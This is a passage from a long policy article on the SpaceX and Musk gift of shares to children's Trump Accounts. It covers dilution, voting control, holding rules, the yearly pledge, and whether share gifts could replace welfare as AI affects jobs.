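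Musk's half, about $8.9 billion, comes out of his own holdings. The company's half costs SpaceX no cash, but its existing shareholders bear the cost through dilution, because issuing new shares reduces the percentage of the company they own. A company normally receives money for new shares, so each share becomes a smaller part of a richer company, but SpaceX will receive nothing for these.

Lin counted 13.58 billion SpaceX shares in mid-October, worth about $1.73 trillion at the November price. Adding 70 million shares would raise the count to 13.65 billion without changing the value of the business, so the price of each share should fall by 65 cents, or 0.5%, to about $126.79. Someone with $10,000 of SpaceX stock would lose about $51.

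Musk owns roughly 45% of the company, so he bears about $4 billion of this loss and other shareholders bear about $4.9 billion. Including his own half, he pays nearly $13 billion of the $17.8 billion, before any tax savings. If he instead owns the 4.8 billion shares Diamandis credited him with, about 35% of the company, other shareholders would bear nearly $5.8 billion.

Berkowitz thought the gift would probably have little effect on Musk or on investors. The effect is proportionally small, since a stock that fell 13% in six weeks can easily move more than 0.5% in a day. But $4.9 billion is close to the Dells' whole donation, and it comes from investors who did not offer to give anything. Some of them are probably parents who own a little SpaceX stock through a fund and whose children will receive the new shares.

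Christopher Brankin of the brokerage Mitrade told Reuters that the gift would create a "massive, financially literate client pipeline" for trading platforms as the children grow up. Owning two shares is unlikely to make anyone financially literate, but brokers could gain tens of millions of customers.

### Why Musk's control barely changes

SpaceX has about 8.25 billion Class A shares with one vote each and 5.33 billion Class B shares with ten votes each, or about 61.6 billion votes in total. The 70 million new Class A shares add only 70 million votes, or 0.1%. The company's gift would reduce Musk's share of the votes from roughly 82% to about 81.9%.

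Musk's own gift in June will reduce his voting power a little more. If he gives away Class A shares, he will still have about 81.8% of the votes. In many companies with two share classes, a high-vote share becomes an ordinary one when its owner gives it away. If Musk had to convert Class B shares like this, he would lose ten votes for each share and the child would gain one, which would leave him with about 81.6%.

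Other investors could not have stopped SpaceX's half of the gift, because Musk had enough votes to win an ordinary shareholder vote on his own. Anthropic, by contrast, needed its stockholders' approval before it could put shares into its fund.

### The rules on donated stock

Trump Accounts must usually hold index funds, but donated stock is an exception. In August 2026, the IRS (2026) proposed investment rules meant to encourage families to choose low-fee mutual funds and exchange-traded funds.

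A large donor transfers approved stock of a publicly traded company to the U.S. Treasury, which passes it to eligible children's accounts, following the donor's instructions as far as the law and its own guidance allow. The Treasury announced this process in *Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts*, two days before the accounts opened in July. The process spares SpaceX from dealing with tens of millions of families, but the gift needs the government's cooperation.

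In September the Treasury and the IRS issued temporary regulations that set a holding period. According to Lin, donated stock must generally stay in the account, unsold, for five years or until the account's "growth period" ends, whichever comes first. The growth period ends on 31 December of the year before the child turns 18. The length of the holding period therefore depends on the child's age, as these dates for a share delivered in December 2026 show.

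| Year of birth | Earliest sale of the share | Earliest withdrawal of the money |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| 2012 | January 2030 | January 2030 |
| 2018 | December 2031 | January 2036 |
| 2026 | December 2031 | January 2044 |

A 17-year-old could sell the SpaceX share within weeks of receiving it. A newborn's family could sell after five years, but would have to leave the proceeds in the account for another 12 years. The holding period therefore does little to make teenagers long-term owners, though taxes and penalties on early withdrawals may discourage them from spending the money.

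The oldest children could also miss out on Musk's share because of the timing. Someone born in 2009 will turn 18 in 2027, so the growth period will end before Musk's lockup does. Gifts to a whole class of children generally must go to those who will still be under 18 at the end of the year. These teenagers may therefore get one share in December and nothing in June, unless Musk finds another way to pay them.

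The holding period helps protect SpaceX's share price, which could drop if millions of families sold on the day the shares arrived. But it also leaves each child exposed to the risk of one company, with no way to reduce it. In late November SpaceX stock was about 44% below its June peak, and a family that owned it through a Trump Account would have been unable to sell during a fall like that.

The rules could still change. The temporary regulations took effect on 30 September and, under American tax law, expire after three years unless the government replaces them with final ones. A gift in December 2026 can therefore rely on the present rules, but not one in 2030. Companies and other interested groups have been commenting on the rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include the firms that would run the accounts, published its *Comments on Proposed Regulations for Trump Accounts*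 (2026) on 1 December.

### Which accounts are active

SpaceX did not define "currently active". As Lin noted, the company has not said how many accounts it expects to pay into, or whether accounts that no parent has claimed will qualify. The size of the gift depends heavily on whether they do, because the Treasury opened more than 60 million of the nearly 70 million accounts automatically.

*The IRS Just Changed the Rules for Trump Accounts* (Rios, 2026) reported that only 7 million to 8 million children had joined by mid-September, when families still had to sign up. If only those children's accounts counted as active, the two shares would cost about $2 billion instead of $17.8 billion, and the company's half would dilute shareholders by less than 0.1%. More parents have probably claimed accounts since then, so the actual cost under this narrow definition would be somewhat higher.

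Either definition is plausible. Rios wrote that no money moves until a parent claims the account, which favours the narrow definition. But Cohn (2026), in *Treasury offers auto enrollment for Trump Accounts*, described automatic enrolment as a pathway for philanthropists to invest in millions of children. It would be of little use for that purpose if gifts could reach only families who had already signed up. Musk's promise to "every child" also fits the broad definition better.

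One compromise would be to set aside a share for each unclaimed account and release it when a parent comes forward. The Treasury might have made this easier by opening the accounts through a master group trust, a single legal arrangement that holds many accounts. It did so to enrol children without revealing anyone's tax information.

A narrow definition would hurt poorer children most, because their families would be the most likely to miss out on the $255 and are the ones for whom it means most. Rios cited a Commonwealth study that found only 5% of eligible low- and moderate-income families had opened an account before automatic enrolment. A grant programme in Maine suggested that voluntary sign-up would have stalled at around 50% of children. Britain's unclaimed Child Trust Funds show that such a problem can last a long time.

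The word "currently" is also ambiguous. SpaceX might count only the accounts that were active on 25 November, in which case claiming one in January would not qualify a child for the company's gift. If it counts accounts on the day of the transfer, families have a reason to claim one before then. Either way, a baby born after the cut-off would miss the first two shares, although Musk's promise of a share every year could make up for that later.

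### Jacquet's argument for capital

While most of the November coverage dealt with the size of the gift, the entrepreneur Denis Jacquet, who wrote *ReHumanAIze*, discussed its purpose in the French magazine Atlantico three days after the announcement. He did not think the gift was a billionaire's whim. He noted that Musk has thought about AI's effect on employment for years, and in his view Musk sees money only as a means to pursue his causes. Jacquet believes that Musk expects AI to eliminate a large share of jobs and wants the next generation to own capital before that happens.

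Jacquet argues that if AI destroys jobs on that scale, income from capital will have to supplement income from work, and that a universal income cannot bring this about. Taken literally, this is too strong, because people keep a UBI when they earn wages, and it supplements those wages as a dividend would. But a UBI does not make anyone an owner, so Jacquet's argument better supports adding ownership than rejecting a basic income.

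He would also have preferred a diversified basket of shares to shares in SpaceX alone, to limit the risk. How much this matters depends on what else is in a child's account. A newborn with the federal $1,000 in an index fund and $255 of SpaceX stock has about a fifth of the account in one company. A child with the Dells' $250 instead of the federal money has about half. A child whose account the Treasury opened automatically, and who has received nothing else, has all of it in SpaceX. If SpaceX's share price halved and nothing else changed, these three accounts would lose about 10%, 25% and 50% of their value.

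Musk could have avoided the problem by giving money for index funds, as the Dells did, but he would first have had to sell shares and probably pay tax on the gain. The Treasury could help by letting families exchange donated shares for an index fund immediately, though donors who want children to keep the shares might then give less. Children could also gradually acquire a mix of stocks if other companies copied SpaceX. Ten companies that each gave $25 of stock would provide about the same amount as SpaceX and Musk, and children would depend far less on any one company. But if all ten were AI companies, a sell-off like November's would hit most of them together.

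Jacquet called such gifts a tool of hope, but did not claim they would make people equal. He thought that giving each generation a few percentage points of capital would serve only as a transition to a different economic model. Musk's gift is still small by that standard. The two shares for every account amount to about 1% of SpaceX, which is one company among thousands. Children as a group would need several more yearly gifts to own 3% of it.

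### A share every year

On Thanksgiving Day, Musk wrote that he would donate another SpaceX share to "all kids in America every year". In October he had called the first share "the first of many" without saying how often others would follow. Lin reported that neither Musk nor SpaceX explained how the yearly gift would work. Musk wrote that he himself would be donating, so the promise does not appear to commit the company.

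Making the pledge yearly weakens a common objection to the original, that it was a one-time gift. Diamandis had described even the largest fortunes as one-time paychecks, and BIEN excludes one-off grants from its definition of a basic income. A share every year is a recurring transfer, and it would reach children not yet born.

It would also favour younger children. If the yearly gifts begin in 2028 and continue until the year before each child turns 18, a child born in early 2026 would collect 18 shares (including the two announced in November), worth about $2,300 at the November price. One born in 2012 would collect four, worth about $510. Older teenagers, who will be looking for their first jobs while AI is changing the labour market, would get the least.

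If Musk owns 45% of SpaceX, one share for each of 70 million children is about 1.1% of his holding, so he could repeat the gift every year for more than 80 years. Each round would cost him about $8.9 billion at the November price. If he gave a share per child for another 18 years and had to convert Class B shares each time, he would still have about three-quarters of the votes, provided nothing else changed. Other shareholders would lose nothing from his gifts, but if the company also repeated its own, each round would dilute them by about another 0.5%.

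Musk has no legal duty to keep the pledge, and this matters more now than it did in October, when he had promised only one share per child and could have delivered it in a single transfer. For the child born in early 2026, 16 of the 18 shares would now depend on decisions Musk has yet to make. He is 55 and would be in his seventies before that child reached adulthood. He could lose interest, fall out with the government that runs the accounts, or die and leave his shares to people with other plans. Trammell and Ho had warned in June that a custom of yearly gifts from the rich could end with a single shock.

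Another weakness is that Musk promised a number of shares instead of an amount of money. Companies often split their stock when the price is high. If SpaceX replaced each share with ten, children's existing holdings would keep their value, but Musk could fulfill the pledge the following year by giving "another share" worth a tenth as much, about $13 at the November price.

Musk could remove most of these doubts by transferring shares to an independent trust, with instructions to distribute them every year and adjust the number after a stock split. Eighteen yearly gifts would take about 1.26 billion shares, roughly a fifth of his holding, worth around $160 billion in late November. The gifts would then no longer depend on Musk's willingness to continue, although they would still depend on the Treasury accepting donated stock each year.

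## Whether gifts of shares can replace state welfare

How much welfare the shares would have to replace depends on how many people AI puts out of work. If it displaces a few workers at a time, unemployment insurance may support most of them until they find another job. If employers stop needing most workers, people will need an income for life. American evidence from late 2026 is much closer to the first case. Young people are finding it harder to get office jobs, but the unemployment rate was only 4.1% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

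### AI and American jobs in late 2026

In November the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) puts the actual number at about 31.9 million, against 33.4 million on the earlier trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 missing jobs are ones that employers would have created if the trend had continued.

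The estimate therefore depends on the choice of trend. If white-collar employment was going to grow half a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 anyway, about three-quarters of the gap would disappear. The researchers also caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. AI is a possible cause, but they have not shown that it is the main one.

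They also found that employers had never hired most of these workers, rather than laying them off. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings for entry-level work was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026. That share barely changed in the economy as a whole.

Two studies of young workers give better reasons to suspect AI. The first, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other occupations, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The economists adjusted for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as higher borrowing costs, so trouble at particular companies cannot easily explain the result. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does the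 work itself instead of helping a person do it.

The other study, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that employment among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees was initially down 5 percentage points. Their earnings were down 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

Layoff announcements are a more direct but less reliable measure. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 75,321 cuts for November, 71% more than in October, and 692,510 since January, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Employers attributed 20,992 of the November cuts (28%) and 142,393 of the cuts since January (21%) to AI, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The AI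 figure for the year is up 160%, even though total cuts have fallen.

The monthly AI figures vary widely. Mureithi cited a count of 87,000 for January to May, which leaves only about 34,000 for June to October, followed by 21,000 in November alone. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that consumer goods makers and insurers, not only technology companies, were now blaming AI.

The count includes planned cuts, some of which will take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Employers also choose which reason to give, and investors may prefer to hear about AI than about falling sales. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) said in its headline that the labour data did not support the employers' explanation. On the other hand, the count leaves out people whom employers never hired. American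 employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a typical month, so the AI cuts announced this year amount to less than 1% of all layoffs and dismissals over the same period.

Martha Gimbel pointed out in *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* that industrial robots lowered American employment between 1990 and 2007 without causing mass unemployment, because most people found other work. AI, however, could affect many more occupations at once than robots did. So far it seems to have hurt people in their early twenties looking for office work the most. They are too old to open a Trump Account, so they cannot receive the SpaceX gift.

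### What the state pays now

Unemployment insurance generally pays a laid-off worker about half of their former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks, according to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). The average payment in recent years has been a little under $500 a week, or around $12,000 over the full 26 weeks. States set their own rules, and some are much less generous. Florida has long paid at most $275 a week, and when unemployment is low it pays for only 12 weeks, or $3,300 in total.

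The programme also excludes many people AI may be affecting. Eligibility depends on past wages, so a graduate who has never had a job usually gets nothing. Most gig workers do not qualify either. If AI reduces hiring more than it causes layoffs, these gaps matter more than the size of the weekly payment.

The federal government spends a little over $5 trillion a year on everything except defence and interest on its debt. Most of this pays for pensions, health care and other benefits, including about $1.6 trillion for Social Security. The two shares that SpaceX and Musk have promised for each account are worth about $17.8 billion in total, roughly what Social Security pays out in four days.

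### How much income the shares could provide

The sums below use the November price of $127.44 and a dividend yield of 4%. They ignore taxes and stock splits.

| Holding | Value | Dividends per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two shares | $255 | $10 |
| 18 shares, if the price stays flat | $2,300 | $92 |
| 18 shares, if the price grows 7% a year for 18 years | $7,750 | $310 |
| An equal part of the whole of SpaceX for each American (about 40 shares) | $5,100 | $204 |
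| About 2,350 shares | $300,000 | $12,000 |

The 18 shares are one gift a year throughout childhood. Each is worth the same on the child's 18th birthday, whenever it was given, so the total is 18 times the share price that day. If the price grows by 7% a year, that comes to $7,750, but inflation of 2.5% a year would reduce its buying power to about $5,000 in today's money. That is a useful sum for a young adult, equal to about ten weeks of average unemployment benefit.

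For the dividends on 18 shares to reach $1,000 a month, each share would have to be worth about $16,700. The price would need to rise 31% a year for 18 years. SpaceX would then be worth about $226 trillion, nearly twice what the world now produces in a year.

Giving away more of SpaceX would not solve the problem. The entire company is worth about $1.7 trillion, and at a 4% yield it would pay each American about $17 a month. If the money went only to the 70 million children with accounts, each would get about $82 a month. SpaceX would have to pay $69 billion a year in dividends, money it could no longer spend on rockets or data centres.

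The gift looks small partly because so many people share it. Burning Glass estimates that 1.5 million white-collar jobs are missing. If SpaceX and Musk instead divided the $17.8 billion among that many people, each would receive about $11,900, close to 26 weeks of average unemployment benefit.

A basic income has the opposite problem, because it has to pay everyone a large amount. Dynan and colleagues calculate that $15,000 a year for each person, slightly less than the poverty line for a single adult, would cost more than $5 trillion. That is nearly as much as the federal government spends on everything except defence and interest. The $17.8 billion would fund it for a little over a day.

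### What a share gift and unemployment insurance each do

Even a much larger gift of shares would not do the same job as unemployment insurance.

| | Shares from SpaceX and Musk | Unemployment insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Children with a Trump Account | Most employees who lose a job through no fault of their own |
| Timing | The child can withdraw money from the year of turning 18 | Payments usually begin within weeks of a layoff |
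| Amount | About $255 per child in November | About half the former wage, up to a cap |
| Main risk | One company's share price falls | Payments end before the worker finds a job |
| Legal right | Only once the shares arrive | Yes, for anyone who meets the conditions |
| Who can stop it | SpaceX or Musk, before they give the shares | Congress or a state legislature |

Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November, the most Challenger has recorded for the industry in one month. A laid-off insurance worker who had earned $60,000 a year would receive about $577 a week in unemployment insurance, or $15,000 over 26 weeks, if her state's cap allowed it. If she had two children, they would have four SpaceX shares worth $510, which she could not use to pay the mortgage.

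Shares can also lose value when people most need the money. The American stock market lost more than half its value between October 2007 and March 2009, and unemployment reached 10% later that year. Spending on unemployment insurance rises automatically in a recession because more people claim it, whereas a family that relied on shares would have less money just as work became harder to find.

Many people in the United States get health insurance through an employer, so losing a job often means losing insurance. Dynan and colleagues expect a large fall in employment to increase pressure for public health insurance. Such insurance would protect a family against a $50,000 hospital bill, which neither two SpaceX shares nor a monthly cheque of $1,000 could pay.

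Neither benefits nor shares replace what people get from work besides income. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, objects in *On AI* (2026) that both UBI and the newer "AI dividends" would give everyone the same amount regardless of need or employment. He wants the government to aim for full employment and use some of the gains from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey that asked 12,000 Americans how people should get an income if machines did almost all paid work. In it, 39% chose a guaranteed public job and 31% chose a universal payment.

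Sperling's approach would help a displaced worker more than one share would, provided the work was useful. In the 1930s, two federal programmes each employed about 3 million people, out of a labour force of about 50 million. Much of that work was construction, which now needs more machinery and skill. Dynan and colleagues think care for children and older people is more suitable, because demand will grow and some of the work needs little training. But people who are too ill to work, or who already care for a relative, would still need another source of income.

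### Bruenig's case for existing welfare tools

Matt Bruenig, who writes about welfare policy, thinks governments already know how to support people without jobs. Fewer than half of Americans have a job, because the population includes children, retired people, students, carers and people who are ill. Rich countries already support these groups with pensions, benefits, free education and public health care. If AI leaves more people without jobs, he argues, governments can expand these programmes. The online magazine The Argument published his essay in March 2026 as *AI could destroy the labor market* and reissued it in September as *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*.

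Bruenig accepts that AI may also do harm that money cannot put right, such as helping students cheat or replacing friendships with chatbots. Nobody can predict all such effects, and each may need its own remedy. But he thinks AI's effect on the distribution of income is a familiar problem, and he says of the existing solutions to inequality and insecurity that "productive technologies make them easier to implement, not harder".

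Suppose, for example, that 100 workers earn $60,000 each, or $6 million in total, and the owners of their companies make $4 million in profit. AI then replaces 20 of the workers and raises total output from $10 million to $12 million. The remaining 80 workers still earn $4.8 million in total, so the owners now make $7.2 million. The government could tax the owners $1.2 million to replace all the lost wages, and the owners would still have $6 million, 50% more than before.

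Automation also weakens the common objection that generous benefits discourage work. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* notes that discouraging work matters less if human labour becomes less valuable. If a machine can do a person's job, the economy loses little when that person stays at home.

The most severe scenario in the study by Dynan and colleagues also supports Bruenig. In it, AI gradually reduces the number of workers by 6%, or about 10 million people in today's labour force, and makes the economy 35% larger after three decades than it would otherwise be. Giving each of those 10 million people $24,000 a year, roughly the average Social Security pension, would cost about $245 billion annually. That is about 2% of the extra output, which would be worth about $11 trillion in an economy of today's size. Each year's payments would be nearly 14 times as large as the SpaceX and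 Musk gift.

New technology makes welfare easier to afford only if the government collects enough tax from the people who profit from it. In this scenario, all the gains go to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government collects only 15% of this income under current law, compared with an average tax rate of 25.9% on all of that group's income. As a result, the federal debt ends up no lower than in a scenario with half as much extra growth.

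American benefits would also need fixing before they could do what Bruenig wants. Unemployment insurance may run out before a worker has retrained for another occupation, and it pays nothing to someone who has to take a job at a much lower wage. Paying benefits for longer would help, but people would then look for work less urgently. In *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, Monroe (2026) argues that very large job losses would require other policies too. Hertel-Fernandez (2026) calls the American system especially stingy in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, and wants unions to run a new version of unemployment benefits and retraining. Litan works out the cost of another option in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

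These criticisms are of America's existing benefits, while Bruenig is writing about what a government can do. Most of the remedies are familiar kinds of social insurance, so they largely support his argument. His editor, John Thomason, added that whether the country would use these tools was "another matter entirely".

### The best arguments for the gifts

Defenders of the SpaceX gift can reply that it adds to welfare and was never meant to replace it. This is true under the gift's terms. A child who receives two shares loses no benefit that day, and the family is $255 richer. But if the gift is an addition to welfare, it does not justify spending less on benefits.

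However, extra savings can unintentionally reduce welfare. Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are old or disabled, is generally unavailable to a single person with more than $2,000 in countable assets. The rules usually count a retirement account once its owner can withdraw the money. Eighteen SpaceX shares at the November price would exceed the limit, so a disabled 18-year-old could lose this monthly benefit because of a gift. Families can avoid this by moving the money into a savings account for disabled people in the year the child turns 17, but they have to know about the rule in time.

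Defenders can also point out that SpaceX is only one company, and that children would receive much more if every listed American company gave them 1% of its shares, as SpaceX and Musk are doing together. The American stock market was worth roughly $70 trillion at the start of 2026, so each of the 70 million children would receive about $10,000. If the companies repeated the gift every year for 18 years and prices stayed flat, a child would reach adulthood with $180,000, enough for about $600 a month at a 4% yield.

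That would be a serious income, but companies are very unlikely to provide it voluntarily. A gift of $700 billion a year is more than all American charitable giving, about $590 billion in 2024. Pension funds own many of the shares, so retired people would pay part of the cost. Investors would also prefer a company that refused to join to one that gave away 1% every year. Only a law could make nearly all companies take part, and the gift would then be a tax, at less than half the 2.5% yearly rate Altman proposed for large companies in 2021.

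The income that shares alone can provide is also limited. If Americans collectively owned every listed company in the country and received a 4% yield, each person would get about $8,200 a year, a little over half of the $15,000 basic income that Dynan and colleagues costed. That amount would rise if AI made companies far more valuable, but until then even complete public ownership of the stock market would not replace most people's wages.

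AI shares might also protect families against job loss, since their price may rise just as wages fall, but the SpaceX gift is too small to protect them much. If the share price rose tenfold, a child with two shares would have about $2,550, and a young adult with 18 would have about $22,900, less than five months' pay for a typical full-time worker. In many families, the shares would belong to the children rather than to the parents, whose wages are at risk. Much of a company's growth may also happen before the public can buy its shares. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

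A final argument is that companies can act while governments are still debating. Dynan and colleagues take the danger of delay seriously. Competition from China eliminated about 1.5 million to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, but much of the policy discussion came after the damage had become hard to reverse. Congress has also let help for workers displaced by foreign trade lapse, so those who lost their jobs after June 2022 cannot claim the retraining, longer benefits and wage insurance that earlier workers received.

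The SpaceX shares may arrive soon, but a baby who receives one in December 2026 cannot withdraw the money until 2044. Governments can deliver money much faster when politicians agree. In 2020 the first pandemic payments reached Americans' bank accounts within three weeks of the law that authorised them.

Congress could also pass laws in advance that would automatically start extra help for workers if unemployment stayed above a set level, as Dynan and colleagues suggest. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, a paper from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about how many jobs will be lost is no excuse for failing to help workers now. Such a law would deal with slow politics better than a private gift, because the payments would go to people who had lost work.

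### Whether gifts make taxes or a public fund more likely

Technology companies could use voluntary gifts to argue against compulsory contributions such as new taxes, by telling Congress that the industry already shares its wealth. Parents whose children own shares might also be less willing to support taxes on those companies. The gifts are too recent for anyone to have measured either effect.

Families with two shares would have little financial reason to oppose such a tax. If the government took 10% of SpaceX and the share price fell by 10%, a child with two shares would lose about $25. The government would gain about $173 billion, or $509 for each American. Even a family with 18 shares per child would lose about $229 per child, so it would still gain overall if the government distributed the money equally.

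Owning shares can change people's opinions as well as their interests. Yotam Margalit and Moses Shayo tested this in England by giving people money to invest for six weeks. Those who invested in stocks moved to the right on questions about equality, personal responsibility and economic policy, apparently because they became more familiar with markets and distrusted them less. The SpaceX gift could have a much weaker effect, because the participants managed their own investments, whereas a child cannot trade the donated shares and may not know about them.

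Bruenig cites a Blue Rose Research poll in which 49% of Americans favoured a special tax on those who profit from AI, to help people who lose work. Asked about the response to AI unemployment, 54% preferred good jobs and only 17% preferred direct income support. Politicians who want to tax AI may therefore find more support if they promise to spend the money on jobs.

Far more money is at stake in tax policy than in the gifts. In the severe scenario of Dynan and colleagues, AI reduces federal debt by 49% of GDP after three decades if capital income faces today's low rates. If the government taxed the gains at the average rate for the richest fifth, the reduction would be 94% of GDP. The difference is about $14 trillion at today's GDP. If gifts persuaded Congress to leave capital taxes low, the public could lose much more than the companies had given.

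The gifts could instead make public ownership more likely. They accustom people to the idea that everyone should own part of the AI industry. Dynan and colleagues give three reasons why ownership might work better than a tax on profits:

- A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax, but selling off the public's shares would face larger political and legal obstacles.
- People may regard dividends as money they have earned and taxes as redistribution.
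- Companies try to reduce their taxable profits, but they want to increase what their shareholders receive.

Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought a just society should spread capital widely among its citizens. Welfare payments can give everyone a minimum standard of living while leaving wealth, and the political influence it brings, in a few hands. This is a good reason to add ownership to welfare, but it applies only weakly to the SpaceX gift, which leaves Musk in control of the company.

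*Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) would separate ownership from redistribution. It argues that taxation is the standard way to share private rewards, and that governments should build public AI models if they want AI to serve the public. It warns that public pension funds’ duty to make money tends to override any wish to use their shares for the public good. A national AI fund could face the same conflict if people depended on its dividends.

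Someone would also have to supply the fund's first assets. The Hoover Institution contrasts Sanders's compulsory transfer of shares with Norway's fund, built from oil revenue, and Canada's pension fund, which invests contributions from workers and employers. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, expects a fund that owns AI stock to involve many hard choices. For instance, a government that borrowed to buy shares would lose taxpayers' money if the returns were lower than the interest. If it taxed only AI companies, it would have to decide which companies counted as AI companies.

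A public fund could nevertheless provide some of the welfare protection that donated shares cannot. Dynan and colleagues describe accounts in which each person would hold a claim on a national fund, could not sell it, and would receive a regular income from it in old age. The government could also let people redeem part of the claim after a specified event, perhaps losing a job. Such a claim would spread the risk across many companies and come with a legal right. It would give people less freedom than a Trump Account, and they might not feel that they owned anything.

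Bruenig is confident in ordinary welfare, but in 2018 he also proposed a national wealth fund that would pay every adult an equal dividend. Dynan and colleagues suggest that the government could start buying small amounts of shares now and buy more if capital's share of national income rose. They think waiting for proof could be risky, because the people who gained most from AI might by then have enough political power to block a tax or a public fund.
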